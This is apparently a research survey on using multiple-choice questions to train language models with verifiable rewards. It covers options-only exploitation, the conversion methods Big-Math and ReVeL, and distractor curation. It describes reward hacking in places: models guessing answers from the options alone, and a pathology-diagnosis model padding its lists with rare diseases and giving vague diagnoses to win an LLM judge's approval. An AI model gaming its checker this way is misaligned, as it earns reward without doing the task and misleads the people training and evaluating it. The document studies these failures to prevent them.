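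Recent models vary greatly in how often they can choose the right answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this with four-option questions from the examination for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Ovcharov first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could repeatedly answer without seeing the question text, which left 8,128 of 11,990. Given only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Filtering with one model therefore did not prevent a stronger one from finding answers without the question text.

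A model that favours one letter can score above chance and so appear to be reading cues in the options. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, because A was correct more often than the other letters. To correct for this, Ovcharov put the right option in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that ignores the content of the options averages exactly 25%. After this correction, GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models were within 3.1 points of chance.

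Options-only accuracy also depends on the form of the options. The Ukrainian options are complete legal statements, which a model can judge without the question. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are labels such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the stem, and options-only accuracy was at chance.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that withholding the options cut the accuracy of 12 models by 31.3 points on 2,576 medical exam questions. The average lead of each provider's larger model over its smaller one also grew, from 10.1 points with options to 13.4 without them.

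Accuracy can fall sharply when the options are removed even if a model was not exploiting them, because some questions then have several acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues judged only 48.9% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions suitable for free-form answers. Removing the options lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy only from 87.3% to 85.9% on suitable MMLU-Pro questions, but from 80.9% to 69.5% on suitable MMMU questions. The gap therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a large average gap does not mean that models exploit the options on every kind of question.

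### When comparing options is the skill

Some ways of using the options require the knowledge that the question tests. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor changes "minor" to "various". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the right wording without the stem. Answering this way takes some knowledge of the law, but it doesn't test whether the model can apply the law to what was asked.

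Balepur and colleagues examined 180 responses from three models that saw only the answer options for grade-school science questions. Some responses used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% if they chose a wrong one. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no reconstruction matched the original word for word.

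*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes between models that work out the question from the options and then answer it, and models that just pick the odd one out. It flags a question for shortcuts only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they reconstruct does not match the original.

Options-only tests also show what models can do without the stem, which may differ from what they do with the whole question. When Balepur and colleagues included the stems, shallow cues still appeared in the reasoning, but usually after the model had already solved the problem. This evidence is reliable only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, which shows that the reasoning is consistent with the choice but not that the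 reasoning led to it.

Some jobs require comparing alternatives. A doctor making a differential diagnosis considers several conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and rules some out with tests and examinations. A policy that learns to do this from multiple-choice questions has learned something useful, and a reward for sound elimination is not obviously spurious. However, the doctor also has to draw up the list, which may not include the correct diagnosis, whereas a multiple-choice question supplies the list and usually guarantees that it contains the answer. Models have trouble with "none of the above", which suggests that skill at choosing from such a list does not fully carry over to cases where the answer may be missing.

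### Whether training on options is the cause

These tests show that trained models exploit options, but not that training on multiple-choice questions taught them to do so. Language models encounter exams and test-taking advice in their pretraining text, and non-reasoning models also do better when given options. The DeepSeek-R1 models that Raman and colleagues tested were smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate R1's responses. Their use of the options could come from the imitated responses or from the original Llama and Qwen models, so it is weak evidence about the direct effect of reinforcement learning.

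General ability is another possible cause. A model that knows more law can recognise more correct legal statements, whatever the format of its training questions. The differences Ovcharov found between models are consistent with this, but the leading models' training data is not public, so outsiders cannot compare how much each model trained on multiple-choice questions. *From Small to Large* found that models trained on medical data relied more on the options than general models did, which hints that the format of training questions matters. But medical training changes much more than the answer format, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of options either.

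Balepur and colleagues prompted the models to use "any strategy necessary", which invites guessing. With a more standard prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 scored slightly lower when shown only the options, mainly because they declined to answer more often, but they still scored well above chance.

In a small experiment, Balepur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in two ways: with GRPO, and with supervised fine-tuning to predict the correct answer directly. Both versions beat chance when shown only the options, and the GRPO version did not do much better than the supervised one. This is weak evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is especially prone to teaching models to use cues in the options. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the answer format. That would require training copies of the same model on the same questions with and without options, then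 testing both copies in both formats.

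## Filtering out multiple-choice questions or converting them

Several dataset builders have tried to prevent guessing without waiting for such an experiment. Some delete all multiple-choice questions. Others have a language model rewrite the questions to work without the options, which keeps some of the data but can change a question's meaning and makes its answer harder to check.

### Who removes them, and for what reason

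Albalak and colleagues required every problem in Big-Math to have a single answer that a program can verify, that has a closed form such as a number or a formula, and that a model cannot easily guess. Multiple-choice questions fail the last requirement because a model generally has a 25% to 50% chance of guessing the right option. They argue that training should teach a model to reason correctly, not merely to answer correctly, and that rewarding lucky guesses works against this. They removed true/false and yes/no questions for the same reason.

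In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics and then on code. They excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions as unsuitable, along with proofs, multi-part questions and questions that refer to figures, but did not discuss the choice further. About 49,000 mathematics problems remained after this and their other filters.

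*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe for financial models, converts multiple-choice questions to prevent reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, in this case by guessing. It converts the questions instead of discarding them because much of the available material consists of exam questions. One of its sources holds more than 38,000 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for financial qualifications.

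These objections concern the reward, not the content of the questions. Albalak and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions may be useful for supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written solutions. Pang and colleagues use them at an even earlier stage. They have DeepSeek-R1 expand the answer key into an explanation of how to reach the answer, then train their model on that text without rewarding it for picking a letter.

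### What deletion costs

Albalak and colleagues started with 643,374 problems, about 18% of which were multiple-choice, and their filter for these matched more problems than any of their others. One collection of American competition problems was 72.7% multiple-choice, and all the filters together cut it from 4,070 problems to 78.

Datasets of questions about images rely on multiple choice even more. Liu and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions make up 43% of Mixed-R1, 80% of R1-OneVision and 45% of VL-Rethinker, three recent datasets for training models to reason about images. Filtering out these questions would leave a fifth of R1-OneVision. Such collections draw on several older datasets, including ScienceQA and GeoQA-Plus, that contain only multiple-choice questions.

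Filters also delete some free-form questions by mistake. Albalak and colleagues combined two detectors. One searches the text for A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order, after removing names such as "rectangle ABCD". The other prompts Llama-3.1-70B to identify multiple-choice questions. They refined the prompt over five to eight rounds, each time reading 100 questions the model had flagged and 100 it had not, until it caught more than 98% of the multiple-choice questions. On olympiad problems and on MATH, the text search removed far more questions than the model did. Albalak and colleagues think that examining these disagreements more closely could recover thousands of problems.

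### Big-Math's conversion, step by step

Albalak and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid losing competition problems written by people, so they had Llama-3.1-405B rewrite the multiple-choice questions in four steps. An invented example of such a question is "A cube has a surface area of 54 cm². Its volume is: A) 9 cm³, B) 27 cm³, C) 54 cm³, D) 81 cm³."

1. Extraction: the model notes that the question is multiple-choice, that it belongs to geometry, and that it gives a surface area and asks for a volume. It also plans the rewrite and the form of the answer, here a number of cubic centimetres.
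2. Reformulation: working from these notes, it writes "A cube has a surface area of 54 cm². What is its volume in cm³?" The answer is now 27 instead of B.
3. Judgement: it checks that the new question does not still offer a short list of possible answers, that the rewrite has not changed, dropped or added any information, and that a reader could understand the question without the old options.
4. Verification: it confirms that the earlier steps produced everything they should have, such as the expected answer format.

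After these steps, 88,983 questions remained. The same model rewrote and judged the questions, so it could easily have missed its own mistakes, and the next test is probably more informative. Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each new question eight times and Llama-3.1-405B three times. They kept a question only if at least one attempt reached the reference answer and the smaller model failed at least once. That left 48,698 questions, which the general filters reduced to 47,010.

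If a rewrite loses a condition that the problem needs, a model is unlikely to arrive at the original answer, so a matching answer is decent evidence that the rewritten question is sound. The test is weaker when the answer is easy to guess. Eleven random guesses at a whole number between −10 and 10 would include the right one about 42% of the time. The test also discards sound questions that are too hard for both models, because nobody can tell these from broken ones without checking them by hand. The remaining questions are still nearly as hard as Big-Math as a whole, judging by how often Llama-3.1-8B solves them. Its success rate is below 20% on 34.44% of the converted questions, compared with 36.50% of the full dataset.

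| Source | Matched by the multiple-choice filters | Converted questions in the final set | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 96,804 | 35,211 | 36% |
| Olympiads | 12,688 | 9,019 | 71% |
| American competitions (AMC and AIME) | 2,962 | 1,878 | 63% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 1,665 | 853 | 51% |
| All sources | 117,018 | 47,010 | 40% |

As intended, the conversion recovered a much higher share of the competition problems than of the school exam questions, but it recovered fewer than half of the questions overall.

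### ReVeL's conversion by type of answer

Big-Math needs only answers that a mathematics checker can read, but questions about art history or street scenes need other kinds of checks. Liu and colleagues designed their conversion system, ReVeL, to account for this. A simple rule picks out questions with numerical answers, and a language model sorts the rest into three types according to whether and how they could be answered without the options. Questions that would still have a single short answer go to keyword matching. Factual questions that need a phrase or a sentence as an answer become open questions. If several answers would be acceptable, or the question makes no sense on its own, ReVeL keeps the options and requires a judgment on each.

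Each type has its own rewriting prompt and its own checker. The examples come from Liu and colleagues, in shortened form.

| Type | Before | After | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Find a refrigerator's efficiency and power use, with three pairs of values as options | The same problem, asking for two numbers separated by a comma, with power in kilowatts: "4.87, 30.8" | Pattern matching |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? Four carmakers, or "not shown" | The same question without options; "BMW", "BMW AG" and the full German name all count | Matching against the accepted names |
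| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four endings | "Goya created this work while holding what professional position?" | A language model |
| Per-option verdicts | Choose the right description of what a car is doing, from five | Mark each of the five descriptions true or false | Comparison of two lists |

The mix varies by subject. Per-option verdicts make up 12.6% of the questions in MME-RealWorld, a set about real-world images, but 50.3% of those in the physics and chemistry parts of EMMA. Many of the EMMA questions ask about chemical structures, and Liu and colleagues kept the options there to avoid relying on a language model to compare molecules. Rules can check the answers to between about 71% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark.

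### Guessing in true/false lists

A list of true-or-false verdicts, one per option, still shows the policy every candidate, including the correct one, so the policy can still compare and eliminate options. If the original question had exactly one correct option, the list is also as easy to guess as the original question, with a 1 in k chance for k options. With five options, a policy that marks one statement true at random and the rest false gets the whole list right 20% of the time. A policy that flips a coin for each statement gets it right only about 3% of the time, because five statements allow 32 patterns of true and false.

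Models do not seem to start out with this trick. On MMMU-Pro, another set of image questions, Liu and colleagues found that between 63% and 86% of the lists that seven models got wrong contained more than one "true". They suggest that models tend to agree with a statement when they judge it by itself. Training could change that, because on questions the policy cannot solve, lists with a single "true" would earn reward more often than other lists, and GRPO would make them more common. Builders could prevent this by varying the number of true statements, but they would have to write new statements.

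Pang and colleagues handle the options differently. They use DeepSeek-R1 to turn a financial exam question into free-form questions, each of which can include one of the options. In an invented example, the exam question asks which item is a current liability: accounts payable, inventory, goodwill or share capital. One new question could ask how a balance sheet classifies accounts payable, and another how it classifies goodwill. A single exam question can therefore yield several training questions, which Pang and colleagues count as a second benefit of conversion.

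The exam key shows that accounts payable are a current liability and that goodwill is not, but it doesn't give the correct classification for goodwill. The model that writes the new question has to supply it and can get it wrong, so Pang and colleagues check that each new question is clear, contains the information it needs, and has a valid answer that is easy to compare with a response. About 32,000 questions passed. A policy could still guess many answers of this kind, because a balance sheet has only a handful of categories.

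### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. Liu and colleagues found only 44.1% of the 900 validation questions in MMMU usable in free form, along with the 48.9% of sampled MMLU-Pro questions mentioned earlier. They first had a language model screen out questions that depend on their options, call for a subjective judgment or are too open-ended, and then had it look for questions with more than one good answer. When they checked samples by hand, they found that the screening had wrongly kept 4% of MMLU-Pro questions and 2% of MMMU questions, and wrongly rejected the same shares.

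The questions were rejected for different reasons. "Ammonia is" has a clear answer if the options are "an elementary substance" and "a compound", but without them, "a gas" and "a base" are just as good. A programming question that defines three strings and asks "which is true?" can't be answered without seeing the statements. Akter and colleagues discarded questions of this kind when they converted their own data.

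Rewriting questions keeps more of them usable than just deleting the options. ReVeL needed per-option verdicts for only 19.9% of MMLU-Pro and 18.2% of MMMU, so about four fifths of the questions in each ended up with no options in the prompt. Comparing this with the screening results suggests that rewording made a further 30% to 40% of the questions usable, although the two procedures applied different criteria.

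It does so by putting back some of the information that the options carried. Goya could have created a work while in exile, while ill or while living in Madrid, and the original question relied on its four endings to narrow this down. The new version asks for a professional position, which makes the answer checkable but also rules out two of the original distractors, political exile in England and the study of classical antiquity in Rome, without the policy having to eliminate them itself.

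Big-Math's judgement step forbids added information, but some questions need it to keep a single answer once the options are removed. If a question asks which of 3, 5, 7 and 11 is a factor of 91, the answer is 7, but without the options 13 is equally correct. A rewrite could ask for the smallest prime factor, which keeps the answer at 7 but adds the conditions "smallest" and "prime". A strict judge would reject the rewritten question. A lenient judge would accept it, and the policy would then train on a slightly different problem from the examiner's.

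### How often the checker is wrong

Free-form answers also need a more capable checker than letters do. Liu and colleagues compared ReVeL's checker, which combines rules with a language model, against a language model alone on 600 responses from three models. The last column of the table gives J, the difference in acceptance rates that determines the speed of learning in Rad and colleagues' analysis.

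| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, all benchmarks | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.94 |
| ReVeL, all benchmarks | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.97 |
| Language model alone, MMMU | 0% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| ReVeL, MMMU | 6.8% | 1.3% | 0.92 |

Overall, ReVeL judged 98.5% of the responses correctly and the language model 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses out of 600. On MMMU, the language model did slightly better. ReVeL's mistakes come mostly from answers that can be written in many ways. A range such as "1.30 ~ 40.45" may appear with a dash, the word "to" or mathematical notation, and no list of accepted forms covers every variant.

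All of these values of J are well above 0.75, the value for a policy that guesses blindly among four options. On this measure, conversion removes much more noise from guessing than the checker adds through its errors. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of free-form questions, because it leaves out correct answers that a policy reaches by luck.

It also assumes that the error rates stay the same during training, but Liu and colleagues measured them on models that had not trained against these checkers. A policy under training gradually shifts towards whatever the checker accepts, as it did towards near misses in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

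Checking answers can also take up much of the available computing power. The rule-based mathematics checker that Chen and colleagues used takes about 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 answers. By contrast, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had to reserve four of their eight GPUs for a 32-billion-parameter model that judged free-form medical answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge nearly halved the computation needed for judging, but it miscounted and misjudged answers, so they went back to the larger model.

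### Vague and over-long answers

The medical experiment also shows how a policy can exploit a free-form checker. Hua and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 959 pathology cases. The model receives a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. It gives a final diagnosis after receiving the results. During training, the judge compares the model's answers with the true diagnosis.

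Hua and colleagues describe two ways models earned reward without improving their diagnoses. Some added the same rare diseases to their answers for every case, because one would occasionally be right. They also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them as a match for many different diseases. Neither trick works on a multiple-choice question, because the policy can choose only one option and cannot change its wording.

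The first trick pays because a longer list has more chances to contain the right answer. When Hua and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for any list that included the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, the model's lists averaged 9.56 entries, close to the limit of ten. They replaced this with a reward that depends on where the true diagnosis stands. If it is in position i on a list of m diagnoses, the reward is

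reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−m/τ))

A correct diagnosis gets a higher reward if it appears earlier in the list and if the list is shorter. The parameter τ controls how steeply the reward falls from one position to the next. Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for cases without test results and 1.5 for cases with them.

With this reward, the lists shrank to an average of 7.39 entries, but they contained the true diagnosis more often (64.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% under the simple reward). The accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

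The formula also suggests why the lists did not become even shorter. At a τ of 0.8, a correct diagnosis earns 1 if it stands alone and 0.78 if it comes first of two. But it earns 0.715 as the first of five and 0.713 as the first of ten, so adding five names to the end of a five-name list lowers the reward by only 0.002. The added names can also earn a tiny reward if one of them is correct.

To deal with vague answers, Hua and colleagues gave the judge a set of diagnoses that doctors had considered for the same case and rejected. A proposed diagnosis is too broad to count if it fits both the true diagnosis and most of the rejected ones. "Liver tumour", for example, would fit hepatocellular carcinoma, but also most of the diseases that a pathologist would need to distinguish from it. The judge also checks for contradictions, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. Either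 fault brings a penalty of 0.3. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a set, so the judge could not test for vagueness this way in the other 575.

A case from Hua and colleagues shows that the habit persisted despite these measures. A 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid, and the true diagnosis was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. Eight of the ten entries on the trained model's first list began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic epithelial tumor". Kaposi sarcoma was not on the list.

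## Keeping multiple choice and improving the wrong options

One reason to keep the options is that a vague diagnosis cannot earn reward on a multiple-choice question. Another, according to Guo and colleagues, is that experts who write exam questions choose distractors that match common confusions, and rewriting the questions in free form discards that work. The teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models, are among those who discard multiple-choice questions or convert them. Guo's team thinks that much of the trouble with multiple choice comes from weak distractors, which can be replaced.

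This argument does not apply to every distractor. If a policy inverts the ratio in the neutralisation question and gets 12.5 mL, it receives no reward in either format, so listing 12.5 mL as an option adds no penalty. A distractor adds something when it suggests a confusion that the policy would not have produced by itself. A policy that would name the right disease from memory may not choose it immediately when a similar disease is listed next to it, and then it has to work out which symptom separates the two. To test whether this helps training, the team kept the stems and right answers fixed and changed only the distractors.

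### Matching the number of options

The first experiment varied the number of options. Guo and colleagues used 8,004 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions of each question with two, four, six, eight and ten options by drawing wrong options at random from the original nine. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each version and tested every trained model on all five. They chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 because they suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on test questions.

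Their variant of GRPO samples eight rollouts per question and compares each reward with the average of the other seven, without dividing by the standard deviation. A correct rollout has an advantage of 1 if it is the only one in its group, compared with 0.57 if half the group is correct. This boosts rare successes less than the standard formula does, which limits the damage from a single lucky guess.

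The table gives accuracy in percent, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Options in training | Test with 2 | Test with 4 | Test with 6 | Test with 8 | Test with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 / 77.61 | 67.82 / 64.19 | 60.50 / 56.34 | 54.28 / 49.50 | 52.44 / 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 / 72.15 | 69.96 / 65.15 | 63.79 / 58.22 | 57.40 / 51.92 | 56.19 / 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 / 71.17 | 69.58 / 64.36 | 64.07 / 57.49 | 59.21 / 52.71 | 57.87 / 49.68 |
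| 8 | 76.76 / 67.68 | 69.65 / 61.59 | 63.93 / 56.34 | 60.92 / 52.13 | 58.17 / 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 / 68.68 | 69.79 / 63.67 | 63.32 / 57.82 | 60.19 / 53.50 | 58.61 / 50.07 |

Llama did best on every test when it was trained with the same number of options as the test had. Qwen did so on three of the five tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching the counts matters more than having many options. Many neighbouring scores in the table differ by less than a point, but a score near 50% on 1,413 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The evidence for matching therefore comes mainly from the corners of the table, where the training and test counts differ most.

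The team also reports that training with too few options does more harm than training with too many. This is true for Llama, which lost 6.2 points on the ten-option test when trained with two options and 3.3 points on the two-option test when trained with ten. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.4 and 8.9 points. Its results fit the team's claim only after a rescaling that divides by the spread of scores on each test, and Qwen's scores on the two-option test are widely spread.

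Part of the mismatch effect is a bias toward certain letters. On a ten-option test arranged so that each letter was right equally often, both models picked A and B too often after two-option training but chose almost evenly among the letters after ten-option training. In two-option training, no letter beyond B earns a reward, so a policy can learn to favour A and B without learning anything about the subject.

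A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. Training with two options raised its score on the two-option test from 81.88% to 86.13% but barely changed its ten-option score, which went from 62.63% to 62.92%. Training with ten options raised the two-option score to 83.79% and the ten-option score to 67.94%. Since ten-option training improved both scores, training with more options seems to have some value beyond matching the test.

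Builders who don't know the test format in advance can mix questions with different numbers of options. With equal shares of two-, four-, six-, eight- and ten-option questions, Llama averaged 66.02% over the five tests, almost the same as the 66.06% from the best single option count. Qwen averaged 58.76%, compared with 59.20% from its best single count.

Builders can also add options. The team cut the training questions down to two options, then had a language model write eight new distractors for each. On the ten-option test, this raised Qwen from 46.66% to about 51%, slightly above the 50.07% it reached with the original ten options, whose distractors were written by humans. Llama rose from 52.44% to about 56%, still short of the 58.61% it reached with the original options. It made almost no difference whether the policy itself or GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, wrote the new distractors.

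### Weak and strong distractors

To study quality separately from number, Guo and colleagues measured how well each distractor attracts a model's mistakes. The model answers the question eight times, and the strength of a distractor is its share of the wrong answers:

strength = times the model chose this distractor / number of wrong answers

Suppose five of the eight attempts at the neutralisation question are wrong, with four answering 12.5 mL and one answering 25 mL. Those distractors have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, and 100 mL has a strength of 0. If the model makes no mistakes, every strength is 0. Strength is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how many errors there are. A distractor chosen only once has a strength of 1 if the other seven attempts are right.

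The team then trained both models on questions with the right answer and one distractor, which was the strongest, the weakest or a random one of the original nine. In eight attempts, a model could pick at most eight of the nine distractors, so the weakest was always one it had never picked. All scores are on the ten-option test.

| Distractors in training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
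| One at random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| The strongest, by the policy's own mistakes | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| The strongest, by the mistakes of the other small model | 52.25% | 46.94% |
| The strongest, by the mistakes of DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |
| All nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Weak distractors lowered accuracy far more than strong ones raised it. Compared with a random distractor, the weakest lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen, while the strongest raised it by 0.8 and 0.3 points, or roughly 11 and 5 questions out of 1,413. Gains that small could easily be noise, and so could the advantage of distractors chosen based on the policy's mistakes, which Guo and colleagues present as a separate finding.

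With weak distractors, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly in all eight attempts rose quickly during training, and its responses became shorter. Questions answered correctly in every attempt provide no learning signal, so the policy soon had little left to learn from. With the strongest distractor or with all ten options, more questions stayed difficult and the responses stayed longer. Weak distractors may therefore hurt training as much by leaving few questions to learn from as by rewarding bad reasoning, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

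According to the paper's abstract, strong distractors make training effective even with two options, but the scores only partly support this. With its strongest distractor, Llama still scored 5.4 points below its ten-option result, and Qwen scored 3.1 points below its own, although the mismatch in option counts explains some of that. Neither model was scored on this test before training, so it is unknown how much either improved, if at all.

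### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues developed Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), a procedure that uses the strength measure to replace weak distractors one after another. In one of their examples, a man is dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack. A catheter shows extra oxygen in the artery to his lungs, and the question asks what a doctor would hear. The answer is a harsh, loud murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone, which fits a hole in the wall between the two main chambers of the heart.

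IDC first has the policy answer the question several times and keeps only the distractors that attract at least one wrong answer. Here the policy was right every time, so IDC kept none and needed three new distractors. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, proposed three other murmurs. When the policy answered again with these as options, two of them drew wrong answers. The third distractor came from the next successful round.

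Once every place is full, IDC tries to replace the weakest distractor. The second model writes one new candidate, the policy answers the question with that candidate among the options, and IDC keeps the candidate only if it is stronger than the distractor it replaced. In the example, this step added a soft, blowing murmur at the tip of the heart. This is a good distractor because a torn muscle at a heart valve, which can also follow a heart attack by a few days, may cause such a murmur, so the policy has to use the oxygen reading to tell the two conditions apart.

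After seven rounds, IDC picks the version of the question with the most working distractors from any round. It breaks ties by choosing the version that the policy answers correctly least often. If that version still has too few working distractors, IDC fills the gaps with original distractors. The seven rounds took about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 questions, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. They are quick because the policy answers with only a letter when IDC measures distractor strength. The policy reasons before answering in training, so a distractor that misleads it when it answers immediately may not mislead it in training.

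A search for options that mislead the policy will also favour options that are correct, since a capable policy tends to choose those. IDC therefore has a language model compare every new distractor with the right answer. On 5,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this check found 652 distractors that were also correct, spread over 222 of the questions (4.44%). Most were synonyms of the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". The affected questions had about three each, so the generator tended to repeat the mistake.

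Under the prompt for this check, two texts match only if they mean exactly the same thing, so an option that differs in meaning from the correct answer but is also a good answer can pass. The 4.44% includes only the duplicates that the check found, and the share of questions with a second defensible answer could be higher. The generator can also get the material wrong. Its explanation for one of the heart distractors attributes the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, which is the wrong diagnosis.

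The team trained on MedQA and tested on five medical sets, four of them multiple-choice. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on original options | Trained on curated options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 39.39% | 40.89% | 42.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.63% | 49.45% | 51.90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.64% | 53.91% | 54.75% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise gains over the untrained models of 3.23 points for Qwen2-7B and 3.27 for Llama. Ordinary training on the original questions provides part of those gains, and curation adds 1.7 and 2.5 points respectively. For the 14-billion-parameter model, curation adds 0.8 points, or up to 1.4 with a different generator. Curation also did better on average than the free-form conversions the team tried with the two smaller models.

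Using a stronger model to write the distractors did not reliably help. Llama reached 52.49% with distractors it wrote itself and about 51.9% with those from four larger models. It also mattered little which model's mistakes determined the distractors' strengths. Choosing Qwen's distractors based on Llama's mistakes lowered Qwen's average by 0.7 points, and the reverse swap raised Llama's by 0.2.

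An appendix repeats the main comparison with three random seeds and reports gains of about 3.2 points for both small models, with a spread of about 0.25 between runs. But the column that should show scores after ordinary training matches the untrained scores to within about 0.1 points on every test. For Qwen, it averages 39.33%, while the main results give 39.39% untrained and 40.89% after ordinary training. The column is probably mislabeled. If so, the repeated runs confirm that training with curated options beats no training, but they don't show whether its smaller advantage over ordinary training is stable.

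Another appendix does include the right comparison, in law. Over three runs on the legal questions in MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 61.72% untrained, 68.32% after ordinary training and 71.05% after training with curated options. But the test set has only about 100 questions, a tenth of the total, so the 2.7-point advantage amounts to about three questions.

### Why fewer spurious rewards may not raise accuracy

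Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge whether each response had the right answer and sound reasoning, and people then checked the judgements.

| Change to the options | Sample | Spurious-reward rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two to ten options, on MMLU-Pro | 400 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| Curated distractors, on MedQA | 200 | 0.260 | 0.110 |

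Both reductions are far too large to be sampling noise. With ten options instead of two, blind guesses succeed a fifth as often, but the rate fell only to about two fifths of its earlier level. If flawed reasoning was about equally common in both versions, some of the remaining spurious rewards must come from something other than blind guessing.

Ten-option training gave more trustworthy rewards than two-option training, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. Averaged over the five tests in the first experiment, Llama scored 2.7 points higher after ten-option training than after two-option training, while Qwen scored 0.1 points lower. On the two-option test, both models scored lower after ten-option training.

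One explanation is that the tests are also multiple-choice. A policy that learns to compare two options without solving the problem is rewarded in training and also scores higher on a two-option test. Cleaner rewards would discourage this shortcut, which could lower the test score even as the policy's reasoning improved. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests would then be a poor measure of the effect of cleaner rewards.

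Work on the theory of noisy rewards by Wen and colleagues and Rad and colleagues showed that the effects of blind guesses largely cancel out over many groups. This suggests that removing the guesses mainly speeds up learning, and that a long enough run may reach similar performance without removing them. Harder options may also make more questions too hard for the policy, and those questions would give it no signal.

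There is also test evidence that harder options are an unreliable defence. In the options-only tests in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, most non-reasoning models still beat chance on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than on the easier ones in MMLU.

The two results are compatible, because they concern different shortcuts. IDC searches for distractors that mislead a policy that can see the stem. It doesn't check whether the right answer stands out when the stem is hidden, and it could make that answer stand out more, because an examiner wrote the right answer and a language model wrote the new distractors. A policy might learn to recognise the one option with a different style. Guo and colleagues did not test their trained models on the options alone. However, this cue can't explain the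 higher scores, because the test questions kept their original distractors and the cue would be useless there.

IDC also picks its distractors once, before training starts. They match the mistakes the policy makes at that point, and some will stop working as it improves. Repeating the procedure during training would be an obvious remedy, but it would take another hour and a half each time.

### Turning open-ended tasks into choices

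Multiple choice can also extend RLVR to tasks that have no reference answer. A program can't check whether a poem is good, but it can check whether a model picked the better of two poems if somebody has already ranked them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea, in a method called VMR-RLVR, to train models for creative writing and general conversation.

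The team trained on about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The policy sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response. The team removed questions the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Answers can be checked exactly against the key, but the key records preferences, and a random guess is right half the time.

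Rewarding only the final choice is a poor check on the reasoning, as one of the examples from a model trained this way shows. The model compares two descriptions of how to make herb tea. It concludes that the first is better because it keeps to the preparation and leaves out sweeteners, but then boxes B, the second. This response would earn full reward if the second description were the preferred one in the dataset.

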